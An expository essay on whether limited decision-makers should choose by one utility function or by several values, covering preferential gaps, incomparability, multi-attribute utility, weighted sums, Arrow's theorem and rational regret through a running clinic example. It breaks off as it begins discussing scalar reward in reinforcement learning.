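# One utility function or several values: how limited decision-makers choose, what each method loses, and when each one stalls

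## One scale or several values: the question and the terms

People, firms and public bodies rarely choose with a single aim. A hospital wants to save lives and also to treat its patients fairly, and a job seeker cares about the pay, the colleagues and the town. Decision theory, the formal study of how to choose, usually handles such cases with a utility function, which gives each option one number, higher for options that are preferred. The alternative is to choose without combining the values into one score. Philosophers and economists disagree about which method is right, partly because they disagree about what is valuable and about what a chooser with limited time, memory and knowledge can be expected to do.

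For example, a clinic director must choose a plan for the coming year. The director scores each plan from 0 to 100 on two values, the health of the patients and how fairly the clinic treats them. Plan A scores 80 on health and 20 on fairness, written (80, 20). Plan B scores (20, 80), and plan C, a compromise, scores (45, 45). Two variants of A differ from it only in health. A-minus is slightly worse, at (75, 20), and A-plus is slightly better, at (85, 20).

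A-plus dominates A because it is better in one respect and worse in none, and A dominates A-minus for the same reason. None of A, B and C dominates another, because switching between any two improves one value and worsens the other. To choose among them, the director has to say how much fairness makes up for a lost point of health, or find a way to choose without saying so.

### How many values there are

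Value monism is the view that there is one fundamental value, to which all others reduce. Value pluralism is the view that there are several, which do not reduce to one another or to anything more basic. Elinor Mason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), distinguishes foundational from non-foundational pluralism. Foundational pluralists hold that there are several values at the most basic level. Non-foundational pluralists accept several values in everyday choices, but explain each by what it contributes to one deeper value. A director who cares about fairness only because fair treatment makes patients' lives go better is a pluralist in everyday choices and a monist at the most basic level, while one who would still want fairness if nobody's life went better for it is a foundational pluralist.

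Values are hard to count because almost any list of them fits under one heading if the heading is loose enough. Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, suggests asking what makes each thing good. Hedonists, who think pleasure is the only good, would say that the pleasure of coffee and the pleasure of finishing a logic proof are each good because they are pleasures. Someone who values both pleasure and knowledge cannot become a monist by inventing the category "pleasure or knowledge". On that view, the coffee is good because it is pleasant, and "or knowledge" adds nothing to the explanation. By the same test, a director who combines health and fairness into an index has not shown that a single value underlies both.

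Authors do not all use these labels the same way. G. E. Moore, a founder of analytic philosophy, thought that personal affection and the appreciation of beauty were both good in themselves and shared one simple property of goodness. Mason classes Moore as a foundational monist because there is one property. Heathwood classes him as a pluralist because there are several basic goods, and reserves "radical pluralism" for the view that each good has its own kind of goodness. The difference matters later because, if goods share one property of goodness, it seems they could have more or less of it.

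The most direct argument for pluralism appeals to cases. W. D. Ross, an early twentieth-century Oxford philosopher, imagined two universes with equal amounts of pleasure, one full of virtuous people and the other full of vicious ones. If the first is better, pleasure is not the only good. Ross then held virtue equal and varied the pleasure to show that pleasure counts too. Monists reply that a bare list of goods doesn't explain why these items are on it and no others. Heathwood points out that monists face the same question about their single good. This seems right, and it makes the explanatory argument weaker than its defenders hoped.

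A clinic director need not wait for that dispute to be settled. The choice depends more directly on whether the director can rank every pair of plans.

### Ranking the options

Preference logic usually starts from weak preference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its entry on preferences. Write X ≽ Y for "the chooser likes X at least as much as Y". The other relations follow from it:

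- Strict preference: X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not.
- Indifference: both hold, so the chooser treats X and Y as exactly equal.
- Preferential gap: neither holds. The chooser does not prefer either option, and does not treat them as equal either.

Preferences are complete when, for any two options X and Y, at least one of X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X holds. They are transitive when X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z always imply X ≽ Z. A director who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates transitivity.

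Suppose a director gives health and fairness equal weight and averages the scores. A-plus scores 52.5, A and B score 50 each, A-minus scores 47.5 and C scores 45. These averages form a utility function, and the director is indifferent between A and B. The sizes of the numbers need not mean anything, since 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 would represent the same ranking. Wang (2025) stresses in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that, on the standard economic reading, such numbers do not measure any inner sensation.

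A second director also prefers neither A nor B, but has a gap between them. Both directors give the same answer about A and B, so a second question is needed to tell them apart. This question replaces A with A-plus. The first director treats A and B as equal and prefers A-plus to A, so by transitivity must prefer A-plus to B. The second director still has no preference between A-plus and B, or between A-minus and B, even though A-plus and A-minus each differ from A by five points of health. A gap can be recognized this way because making one option slightly better or worse does not create a preference. Economists have known this test since at least 1958, when R. Duncan Luce published a version and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

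No utility function can represent the second director's preferences. If A and B get different numbers, the function implies a preference between them that the director does not have. If they get the same number, then A-plus, which needs a higher number than A, also gets a higher number than B, and the director does not have that preference either. Completeness is therefore necessary for a utility function, as *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) also notes. Transitivity is necessary too, and for a finite list of plans the two conditions together are enough. When the options are gambles, the standard theory adds independence and continuity. Gustafsson examines all four conditions in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

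A rational chooser may not need complete preferences. In 1962 the game theorist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory, and *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes the passage in its introduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in many everyday cases people neither have complete preferences nor need them.

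### Incommensurable values and incomparable options

The words "incommensurable" and "incomparable" are easily confused. Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* (2015), calls items incommensurable when no common unit can measure them, and incomparable when no comparison holds between them at all. The term "incommensurable" goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side cannot be written in whole numbers. The two lengths are still comparable, since the diagonal is longer than the side.

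Health and fairness plausibly have no common unit, but the director can still compare some plans. A plan at (80, 20) is surely better than one at (1, 21), and the director can see this without knowing the trade-off rate, which is how much of one value makes up for losing one unit of the other. Heathwood's example compares the value of understanding Einstein's theory of relativity with the pleasure of one lick of a lollipop. Two incomparable options, however, cannot share a unit, because a shared unit would make them comparable.

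Chang adds that things can only be compared in some respect. Cheese, for example, is better than chalk as food. Plan A is clearly better than plan B for health and worse for fairness, so anyone who calls the two plans incomparable must mean that they are incomparable overall, as plans for the clinic.

Philosophers do not use these terms consistently. In the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. This is close to what Chang means by "incomparable". An earlier version of that entry recommended keeping "incommensurable" for the lack of a unit of measurement. Chang's division is more useful because it has separate words for the lack of a unit and the lack of a comparison.

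A preferential gap is a fact about the chooser, while incomparability is a claim about the options, so people can agree that the gap exists and disagree about what explains it. Some philosophers think the options are comparable and the chooser just doesn't know how they compare. John Broome attributes the gap to vagueness. Words like "better" have borderline cases, as "bald" does, and it may be neither true nor false that A is better than B. Chang thinks two very different options can be "on a par", a fourth way of being comparable besides "better", "worse" and "equal". The second director could give the same answers about A, A-plus and B under any of these accounts.

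### Where the two questions come apart

Having several values doesn't always create gaps, and gaps can also occur with a single value.

A pluralist director might hold that health and fairness are separate and irreducible, always put health first, and use fairness only to break ties. This rule gives a complete ranking of the five plans (A-plus, A, A-minus, C, B) without a trade-off rate between the two values. Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher and a leading pluralist, went further. He called it "utterly baseless" to assume that people can weigh two considerations only by using a third common to both. James Griffin proposed that people rank very different goods by their worth to a life, and that this gives a single scale without a single value behind it. Mason and Heathwood both doubt that Griffin's scale differs from a single value under another name. Their doubt does not apply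 to the health-first rule, which uses only the two values and their order.

Conversely, a chooser with only one value might still be unable to rank some options. Chang, in the *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on the subject, uses pleasure as the example. The lazy pleasure of lying in the sun differs in quality from the sharp pleasure of hearing good news, and that difference might leave the two unranked even for someone who values nothing but pleasure. Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century philosopher, had mocked the idea that the pleasure of a cigar, multiplied by 127 or by 1,077, would equal the pleasure of a Beethoven symphony. Heathwood answers that this shows at most that there is no exact ratio between the two pleasures, and one may still be greater than the other. That is a fair reply to Brentano, and it leaves Chang's example as a possible case of unrankable pleasures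 rather than proof that they exist.

Uncertainty provides a firmer case. Suppose a director cares only about health and has two plans, one better in a mild winter and the other better in a hard one, with no idea how likely either winter is. Herbert Simon observed in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that each option then has a list of payoffs, one for each possible consequence, which has the same structure as a list of scores on several values. The director may well have a gap between the two plans, even though health is the only value involved.

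Whether one scale is enough depends on the chooser's preferences over whole options. In Wang's example, one shopper may be indifferent between a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges, while another has a gap between them, neither preferring one bundle nor being indifferent, even though apples and oranges differ in kind for both shoppers.

### Choosers with limits

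Simon, an economist and political scientist, criticized the idea of "economic man" in his 1955 paper. This imaginary chooser knows nearly everything relevant, has stable and well-ordered preferences, and can calculate which option comes out highest. In the classical theory, the chooser must attach a payoff to every possible outcome and rank every payoff against all the others. Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or could do it, in choices of any complexity. In a chess position from the middle of a game, eight moves by each player allow roughly 10^24 legal continuations. Simon tried two such positions and found that he could look for a good move, instead of the best one, by examining fewer than 100 continuations.

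A bounded decision-maker is a person, organisation or machine that must choose with limited time, memory, computation and knowledge. An especially important limit for a chooser with several values is the lack of weights for adding them up. Someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige, for example, generally has no such weights, and Simon held that a theory should start from this fact about the chooser.

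Some economists attribute every case of incomplete preferences to bounded rationality. Wang disagrees, citing Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even if the student knew exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare, he might prefer neither option. If that is right, more information would complete some preferences but not others. A minority of philosophers hold that all such choices are hard only because the chooser lacks knowledge. In practice, a director who cannot rank A and B may be unable to tell whether more information would help.

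Limits also make it important to separate a standard of right choice from a procedure for choosing. The standard defines what makes an option right, and the procedure is how the chooser picks one. Mason gives the example of a consequentialist, who thinks the right act is the one with the best consequences. People who constantly try to calculate the best consequences may do worse than people who follow simpler rules, so a consequentialist can keep the standard and recommend the rules. For the same reason, a monist may advise people to think in terms of several values.

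A décision procedure can also use a single score while the standard for judging it uses several values. Wang describes work by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of possible settings for the rules that allocate donated livers in the United States. Once its settings are fixed, a rule ranks all patients by one number, such as medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor hospital. But the researchers judged the rules by several measures, including total deaths, differences in access between regions and transport distance. They identified the rules that no other rule dominated and left the choice among those to policymakers.

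Critics of the single function say that it loses information. With equal weights, plans A and B both score 50, and so would a plan at (50, 50), so someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether the clinic is failing on health, on fairness, or moderately on both. Critics of several values say that they leave the chooser exploitable or stuck. A director with gaps between A and B and between B and A-minus might swap A for B and then B for A-minus, losing five points of health. This is the simplest form of a money pump, a series of acceptable trades that leaves the chooser with less than they could have kept by not trading. A more careful director might refuse to leave A for any plan that scores lower on either value. That rule prevents the loss, but the director will also reject C, and B however much fairness it offers, and will move only to a plan like A-plus.

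## How several values are encoded in one utility function

Decision analysts, who help firms and governments choose, use a standard procedure called multi-attribute utility theory to turn several values into one utility function. Its best-known textbook is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). An attribute, such as the clinic's health score, measures how well an option does on one value.

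### From a list of values to a score

The clinic director has already listed the values and scored every plan on each. The third step is to find the trade-off rate. An analyst might ask how many points of fairness the director would give up to gain ten points of health. If the answer is fifteen, a point of health is worth one and a half points of fairness, so the weight on health must be one and a half times the weight on fairness, for example 0.6 and 0.4.

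Analysts often combine several values by converting each into money. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) describes a doctor choosing between university posts. If two posts are equally prestigious, the doctor is indifferent between earning $100,000 in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor, so living in Los Angeles rather than Ann Arbor is worth $20,000 a year to the doctor. The analyst prices differences in prestige the same way and adds everything to the salary. This common simplification assumes that the premium for a city is the same at every salary, although a better-paid doctor might well pay more to live in a city such as San Francisco.

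The fourth step is to choose the form of the function. The most common form is the weighted sum:

u(x) = w1·u1(x1) + ... + wn·un(xn)

Here x1 is the option's level on the first value, u1 turns that level into a score, and w1 is the value's weight. Analysts usually scale each score from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, and choose weights that add up to one. The clinic's scores go up to 100 instead of 1, which doesn't change how the options rank.

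The table also shows two alternatives to the sum. The weighted product raises the health score to the power 0.6 and the fairness score to the power 0.4, then multiplies the results. The plain product multiplies the two scores directly.

| Plan | Health, fairness | Weighted sum | Weighted product | Plain product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | 85, 20 | 59 | 47.7 | 1,700 |
| A | 80, 20 | 56 | 45.9 | 1,600 |
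| A-minus | 75, 20 | 53 | 44.2 | 1,500 |
| C | 45, 45 | 45 | 45.0 | 2,025 |
| B | 20, 80 | 44 | 34.8 | 1,600 |

The weighted product ranks the compromise plan, C, above A-minus, and the plain product ranks it first. An equally weighted sum ranked C last, and no other weights in a sum would rank it first. The rankings differ because a sum trades one value for another at a fixed rate, while a product makes a point of each value worth more as that value gets scarcer. Under the weighted product, a point of health is worth about 0.4 points of fairness at plan A, where fairness is low, and six points at plan B, where health is low.

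The weights depend on the units used to score each value, so a weight of 0.6 on health does not show that health is more important than fairness. If the director doubled every health score, each new point of health would be worth half as much, and the ratio of the health weight to the fairness weight would have to be 3 to 4. Fairness would then have the larger weight, even though the director's preferences had not changed.

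### When adding is legitimate

An additive function can represent preferences over three or more continuously varying values exactly when the values are mutually preferentially independent. As Smith and Dyer explain, trade-offs among any of the values must not depend on the levels of the others. Suppose the director adds staff morale as a third value. If the director would give up more fairness for health when morale is low than when it is high, the condition fails and a sum will misrepresent their preferences.

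Two values need a further condition. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, include an exercise that shows why. Someone choosing an apartment prefers:

- five rooms on floor 12 to four rooms on floor 20
- four rooms on floor 5 to two rooms on floor 12
- two rooms on floor 20 to five rooms on floor 5

These preferences are consistent, and they are compatible with always wanting more rooms and a higher floor. But they can't be represented by a utility that adds a score for rooms to a score for floor. The three preferred apartments and the three rejected ones have the same room counts (five, four and two) and the same floors (5, 12 and 20), in different combinations. Adding the scores would therefore give both groups the same total utility, but the preferred group's total has to be higher.

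Even when a sum is legitimate, an analyst can easily build the wrong one. Analysts usually find the curve for each value by asking which level lies halfway, in value, between the worst and the best. Smith and Dyer imagine someone who judges a future by multiplying its quality, from 0.2 to 1, by the square root of its length in years and by a term for consumption. This person would naturally call 0.6 the halfway quality. But the analyst has to take logarithms to turn the product into a sum, and on that scale the halfway quality is about 0.45. An analyst who adds up curves built from answers like 0.6 can therefore rank futures incorrectly.

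The simple question works if an improvement on one value is worth the same whatever the levels of the others, a condition Smith and Dyer call difference independence. Otherwise the analyst has to ask about two trade-offs at once. Smith and Dyer report that almost nobody does this because the questions are so hard.

Under uncertainty, an additive utility function requires a stricter condition, additive independence. A coin toss between plans at (80, 80) and (20, 20) and a coin toss between plans at (80, 20) and (20, 80) both offer an even chance of 80 or 20 on each value, so additive independence requires the director to be indifferent between them. A director who dreads failing on both values at once will prefer the second toss, and no additive function can express that preference. The lecture notes *Multiattribute Utility Theory* still suggest the sum as a first approximation for complex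 problems. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (Keeney, 1971) derives more general forms, which include the sum as a special case, from a weaker condition called utility independence, under which preferences among gambles on one value do not depend on the fixed levels of the others.

### Numbers for any complete ranking

A chooser who fails these tests may still have a utility function of another form. For a finite set of options, complete and transitive preferences are enough to guarantee one. In *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, Fishburn (1970) suggests calling such results the "fundamental theorem of utility".

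In their proof, Osborne and Rubinstein assign the number 1 to the least preferred option, or to all of them if several tie. They then remove what they have numbered, assign 2 to the least preferred of the rest, and continue until nothing remains. They apply this to a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats and a customer who wants to sit as far back as possible, and as far left as possible within a row. The worst seat gets 1 and the best gets 2,000.

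The cinema customer has a utility function despite never trading distance from the screen against distance from the left. So does the director who always puts health first and uses fairness only to break ties. If health and fairness scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, then 101 times health plus fairness gives exactly the director's ranking, because one point of health adds 101 and fairness can add at most 100. A person can therefore have a utility function without being a monist. The function represents the order of the options, and a pluralist may arrive at that order using two separate values and a rule of priority.

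The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many options. Gérard Debreu gave the classic exception in 1954. Suppose health and fairness can each take any value between 0 and 1, and the director gives health strict priority. At every level of health, the director prefers full fairness to none, so the utilities of those two options mark the ends of an interval on the number line. Intervals for different levels of health cannot overlap, because any plan with more health beats every plan with less. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so every level of health would need a fraction of its own. But Georg Cantor had proved that there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no utility function can represent these preferences.

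This exception matters more to theorists than to limited decision-makers, who can distinguish only finitely many levels of health. But it shows that a ranking can be complete, transitive and easy to follow without having a utility function.

### The exchange-rate dilemma

Monists can argue that the need for a trade-off rate counts in their favour. If there is a principled reason for the rate between health and fairness, the director really values whatever supplies that reason. If there is no such reason, the choice between A and B is arbitrary, and the director has gained nothing by recognizing two values. The representation theorem doesn't resolve this, because it takes a ranking as given and the monist is asking what justifies the ranking.

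Some pluralists can accept a principled rate. Heathwood notes that Moore's single property of goodness could serve as a common measure. The rate between pleasure and knowledge would reflect how much goodness each contains, while the two remained separate reasons why things are good. The dilemma then becomes the dispute about whether to call Moore a monist. Accepting such a rate is harder for radical pluralists, who think that each good has its own kind of goodness. Chris Kelly, whose argument Heathwood describes, thinks even they are committed to a comparison, because an ideal judge would want each good thing as strongly as it is good, and any two desires can be compared in strength. But someone with a preferential gap between A and B has reason to doubt that all desires can be compared this way.

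Williams's claim that people can weigh two values without a third consideration fits ordinary experience. In his example, people weigh beauty against cost without treating either as a form of the other. But this doesn't answer the monist's question of what makes one weighing better than another. Many pluralists appeal to practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the good judgment of a virtuous person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves the question open unless someone explains how such judgment works. If wise people see which option has more goodness, the pluralist is comparing options by a single value, as the monist does.

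On Griffin's scale of worth to a life, people first rank goods by considering what they are like, and quantities of value then come from the ranking. The representation theorem shows that deriving quantities this way is coherent, but worth to a life may still be a single value under another name. One possibility discussed in the encyclopedia is that such worth is a matter of self-interest, which people use only when their other values fail to decide. That would be fine for art. For example, someone who cannot rank *Guernica* against *War and Peace* may still hang the Picasso to impress friends. But it would be a frivolous way to settle a moral question, such as which patients a clinic should treat first.

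Chang answers that people compare options by a covering value, a broader value that has the others as parts. "Being a good plan for a public clinic" might be one. Chang argues that the weights on health and fairness cannot come from those two values alone, because the weights change with the circumstances, and the same circumstance can matter differently in different choices. The encyclopedia raises the question of how the covering value determines the weights. If they are part of its definition, as the proportions of gin and vermouth are part of the recipe for a martini, the covering value does not explain them. If they follow from its being a single thing that the director wants more of, it looks like the monist's value.

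There are other possibilities between those two. Under Heathwood's test, monism depends on what makes each thing good, and a clinic's public mandate might settle how much fairness counts in its plans without being what makes fair treatment good. The other half of the dilemma also requires too much precision. The director may have good reason to give health more weight than fairness but no reason to prefer 0.6 to 0.7. In a weighted sum, A beats B at any health weight above 0.5, so the choice is justified even though the exact weight is arbitrary. If the reasons don't settle whether the weight is above or below 0.5, the monist's complaint is stronger, and some theories respond by keeping a set of utility functions.

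### When each value supplies only a ranking

All of these replies assume that the director can compare gains on different values at least roughly. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, doubt that people can do this even in everyday choices. In their example, a university is choosing between two job candidates. One has a citation score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other has 40 and 7. If research and teaching have no common unit, nothing determines whether a 22-point lead in citations outweighs a 3-point deficit in teaching. The scores are then useful only for ranking the candidates on each value separately.

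Rankings are hard to combine. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about combining the rankings of different voters, and Walasek and Brown apply it to different values within one person. It concerns four conditions on a rule for combining rankings:

- The rule gives a complete and transitive ranking, however the separate values rank the options.
- If every value ranks X above Y, the rule does too.
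- The way the rule ranks X and Y depends only on how the values rank those two.
- No single value decides every comparison on which it has a preference.

With three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting among the values is a natural rule to try, and it fails the first. Walasek and Brown give an example with three numbered apartments. From best to worst, the orders are:

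- by location: 1, then 2, then 3
- by rent: 2, then 3, then 1
- by size: 3, then 1, then 2

Apartment 1 beats 2 on location and size, 2 beats 3 on location and rent, and 3 beats 1 on rent and size. A chooser who prefers whichever apartment wins on more criteria therefore has circular preferences.

Adding up the ranks avoids circles but fails the third condition. In a second example with seven attributes, the totals for the three apartments are 13, 14 and 15, so apartment 1 is best because it has the lowest total. If apartment 2 goes off the market and the chooser ranks the other two again, apartment 1 totals 11 and apartment 3 totals 10, so apartment 3 is now better although neither apartment has changed. The health-first rule fails the fourth condition because health always overrides the other values. A rule that ranks X above Y only when X ranks higher on every value is transitive, as Osborne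 and Rubinstein note, but it leaves options unranked whenever two values conflict.

Walasek and Brown think this helps explain why people choose inconsistently. They cite evidence that how much people will pay for pain relief depends strongly on how much money they have available, which would be surprising if everyone traded money for pain relief at a fixed rate.

Walasek and Brown's argument is convincing about precise rates, but it doesn't follow from the lack of a common unit that the director has only rankings. If she knew only how the earlier plans at (80, 20) and (1, 21) ranked on each value, she would have no basis for choosing between them, because each wins on one value. Yet the first is clearly better. Walasek and Brown discuss a similar case from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, in which a pregnant patient has a dangerous brain infection and treatment would raise the chance of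 miscarriage by 0.00001. Nobody would hesitate to treat the infection. They reply that a rule without trade-offs could produce the same choice. It could, but a rule that ignores tiny risks uses the size of the difference, which a ranking doesn't include. A rule that always puts the infection first needs only rankings, but it would recommend treatment however high the risk of miscarriage became.

Even when the size of differences on each value is known, a weighted sum also requires a way to compare differences in health with differences in fairness. The plain product of the two scores requires no common unit, because doubling every health score doubles every product and leaves the ranking of the plans unchanged. However, both scales need a meaningful zero, and counting health and fairness equally in the product is still a judgment about how much each matters.

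### How many judgments the chooser must make

Asking three halfway questions per value gives five points on each curve, including the two ends. Setting the weights takes one fewer trade-off question than there are values. An additive function therefore requires seven judgments for two values and 39 for ten, plus any questions to check independence. Smith and Dyer mention a US Air Force model that used 134 attributes to compare 43 ideas for future systems. At that rate, it would need 535 judgments, plus 5,762 scores to place each idea on each attribute. The analysts had project teams agree on the general shape of each curve before assessing points on it. Smith and Dyer point out that these shapes are meaningful only if difference independence holds.

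The count would be far higher without any independence. Ten values with five levels each have almost ten million combinations, and the chooser might have to consider each one separately. Bacchus and Grove (2013) survey conditions that let the chooser split a large utility function into smaller parts, much as independence simplifies calculations with probabilities.

The alternative to encoding is to compare whole options in pairs. This is manageable for the clinic's five plans, which form ten pairs, but the Air Force's 43 ideas form 903. People also make mistakes with far fewer options. Osborne and Rubinstein report on a questionnaire in which roughly 1,300 respondents compared all 36 pairs of nine holiday packages that differed in city, hotel, food and price. Only 15 percent gave fully transitive answers. A quarter gave intransitive answers about three packages, two of which were identical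 except for the order in which their features were listed.

A weighted sum cannot produce circular preferences, but its weights come from people who are prone to them. Many of the consistent respondents seem to have followed a simple rule, such as looking only at the price. The questionnaire also had no option for a preferential gap, so respondents who could not rank two packages had to pick one or call them equally desirable. This may have caused some of the circular preferences.

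## What a single number leaves out

Even if the clinic's scores for health and fairness are correct and the director has not forgotten any value, combining the scores into one total can discard information that matters to the choice.

### The scores behind the total

With weights of 0.6 on health and 0.4 on fairness, plan A at (80, 20) totals 56, as do plans at (56, 56) and (40, 80). If fairness becomes more pressing and the director swaps the weights, the three totals become 44, 56 and 64. A director who kept only the old totals cannot work out the new ranking.

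The director could recover the separate scores by adding a second total with different weights. From Plan A's totals of 56 and 44, she could work out that it scores 80 on health and 20 on fairness, because two equations determine two unknowns. But with ten values she would need ten totals, which take as much room as the original scores. It is simpler to choose by the total and keep the scores on file. Losing the scores is a serious problem for choosers with too little memory to keep them, and for people who receive only the total, such as a board that sees one rating per clinic.

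### Plans that no weights select

The director might reasonably want the compromise plan, C, at (45, 45). No weighted sum will select it. If w is the weight on health and 1 − w the weight on fairness, the totals are:

- A: 80w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 60w
- B: 20w + 80(1 − w) = 80 − 60w
- C: 45w + 45(1 − w) = 45

The totals of A and B always add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more. C's total is 45 at every weight, so C always loses, even though no plan dominates it.

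On a graph with health on one axis and fairness on the other, the straight line from A to B passes through (50, 50), and C lies just below it. The undominated options form the Pareto front, and C sits in a dent in that front. Weighted sums cannot find options in such dents, which *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) describes as a fundamental limitation.

The limitation comes from adding the scores, and other ways of combining them into one number avoid it. Multiplying the scores, for example, ranks C first. *SURF* (2026) lists several more methods that engineers use, including Tchebycheff scalarization, which ranks plans by their largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. With equal weights and an ideal of (100, 100), A and B each fall 80 points short on their weaker value and C falls only 55 short, so C ranks first again.

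With suitable weights, this method can select any undominated plan that falls short of the ideal on every value. To favour one such plan, the director divides every plan's shortfall on each value by the favoured plan's shortfall on that value, so the favoured plan's shortfalls all count as 1. Another plan can do as well only if it falls no further short on any value, and because no plan dominates the favoured one, the two must then have identical scores.

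Missing C may not matter much. If the clinic could run A and B in alternate years, it would average (50, 50), which is better than C on both values. C is worth having only if alternating is impossible, or if the director cares about balance within each year. In an experiment on reducing bias in machine learning, *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* compares a weighted sum with a method that can reach the dents. The two methods produced similar fronts, although the weighted sum required trying more combinations of weights.

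### Gaps recorded as ties or preferences

A product does not help a director who has a preferential gap between A and B, because no utility function can represent a gap. The director has no preference between B and any of A-plus, A and A-minus. A utility function can tie at most one of the three with B, since any two that tied with B would also tie with each other, so it has to rank the others above or below B. Equal weights put A-plus above B and A-minus below it, while weights of 0.6 and 0.4 put all three above B.

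The small-improvement argument applies similar reasoning to the value of the plans themselves. It has four premises:

- Neither A nor B is better than the other.
- A-plus is better than A.
- A-plus is not better than B.
- If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.

So A and B are not equally good, although neither is better. This contradicts the common assumption that either one of two options is better or they are equal, which *The Possibility of Parity* calls a trichotomy. The assumption holds for numbers, since one of two different numbers is always larger. If the argument is sound, no utility function could describe the value of these plans, even for a director who knew everything about them.

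The premise that A-plus is better than A is plausible because A-plus dominates A, but dominance doesn't quite guarantee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Chang's view that adding pleasure to a life might not improve it, because the life could become unbalanced. But it would be strange to say this about five more points of patients' health. Most of the disagreement is about the two premises that deny that one option is better than another.

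Philosophers who attribute gaps to ignorance can reply that A-plus may be better than B even if the director can't see that it is. On this view, a correct utility function exists but the director doesn't know it. The same could be true of Sartre's student, who might know every consequence of his choice but not how much each one matters.

If "better" is vague here, as Broome thinks, the claim that A-plus is not better than B may be neither true nor false, in which case the argument relies on premises that are not true. Broome also argues that vagueness rules out incomparability. If it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then only A has any claim to be better, and Broome concludes that A is better. Critics have offered counterexamples to this inference. If the vagueness account is right, each way of making "better" precise gives a complete ranking, and a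 set of utility functions can represent all of these rankings.

Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but holds that the options are still comparable, because they are on a par. Part of the case for this is a chain of small steps. A plan at (20, 20) is clearly worse than A, which dominates it. Raising its fairness one point at a time turns it into B after 60 steps. If such a small change in one respect can never make comparable plans incomparable, then A and B are comparable. *Parity and Comparability* objects that this assumption may beg the question, since someone who believes in incomparability can deny it. The chain also resembles the fallacious argument that a man with a full head of hair can never become bald by losing one hair at a time.

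Chang distinguishes parity from vagueness partly by whether people may choose arbitrarily, and thinks there is always something wrong with doing so when two options are on a par. Wang disagrees and sees nothing wrong with flipping a coin between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Wang seems right about holidays, so the test does not identify parity reliably.

### Regret for what the chooser gave up

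Even a director who ranks A above B gives something up by choosing A. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A wins by 56 to 44, but the clinic forgoes 60 points of fairness, which the total doesn't show. Williams and the philosopher Michael Stocker argued that someone can choose correctly and still reasonably regret what they gave up. Johnson (1996) explains that this is puzzling because, if it is irrational to choose anything but the best option, regretting the rejected option means regretting not having acted irrationally. Pluralists answer that the rejected option was better in one respect, and that a gain in something else does not replace what was lost.

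Thomas Hurka challenged this answer in "Monism and Rational Regret". In a reply to critics, Hurka (1996) argues that rational regret requires the lost good to be distinct from the chosen one, but not of a different kind. Suppose a hedonist can give ten units of pleasure to one person or five to another. Giving the ten is right, but the other person misses out on five units that are not part of the ten. If both options had benefited the same person in the same way, the ten would have included the five and there would be nothing to regret. Hurka says the same about pleasures at different times, and about pleasures as different as eating bagels and discussing philosophy. The regret should be proportional to the lost good, and so weaker than the satisfaction with the greater good.

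Stocker (1996) argues that a hedonist who cares about who gets the pleasure is already a pluralist. A parent who spends most of their free time with a sick child can reasonably regret neglecting the child's brother, because each child matters separately, but nobody should regret seeing *Fargo* at one cinema rather than another if the pleasure would have been the same. Hurka replies that a theory is monist if it gives one explanation of what makes all good things good. For a hedonist, that explanation is pleasure, whoever feels it. Hurka also notes that Stocker's argument is about distributing goods between people and does not cover one person's pleasures at different times.

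McIntyre (1996) raises a more difficult objection. Someone who reads an Edith Wharton novel instead of her short stories, correctly expecting to enjoy it more, might still miss the pleasure of finishing a story in one sitting. A monist can say that this pleasure would have been different, but must also say in what respect it would have been better. Hurka replies that people can wish for an outcome just because it would have been good, and that pluralists, too, consider only part of an option's value when they call it better with respect to knowledge. The second reply is weaker because pluralists think knowledge matters in itself, while hedonists don't think this about the source of a pleasure. The encyclopedia makes the related point that Hurka can explain regret but not regret for a specifically moral loss.

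Hurka's article, which Hooker (1996) thinks settles the matter, seems to show that reasonable regret is not enough to prove pluralism. But it does not show that a total alone can explain regret, because Hurka's hedonist has to remember that a particular person went without five units of pleasure, and the total of ten does not include that fact.

A director who knows that the clinic gave up fairness can apologize to the patients who lost out, or give fairness more attention next year. Heathwood calls it "uncompensability" when a better instance of one good does not fully make up for losing another. Uncompensability is compatible with a trade-off rate, since the director may be indifferent between two plans even though patients who lose under one of them receive nothing in return.

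### The dispute about scalar reward

Computer scientists have had a similar argument about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is usually a scalar, a single number given after each step. In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximizing reward could explain intelligence and its associated abilities. They wrote that a scalar reward could represent weighted combinations of objectives.

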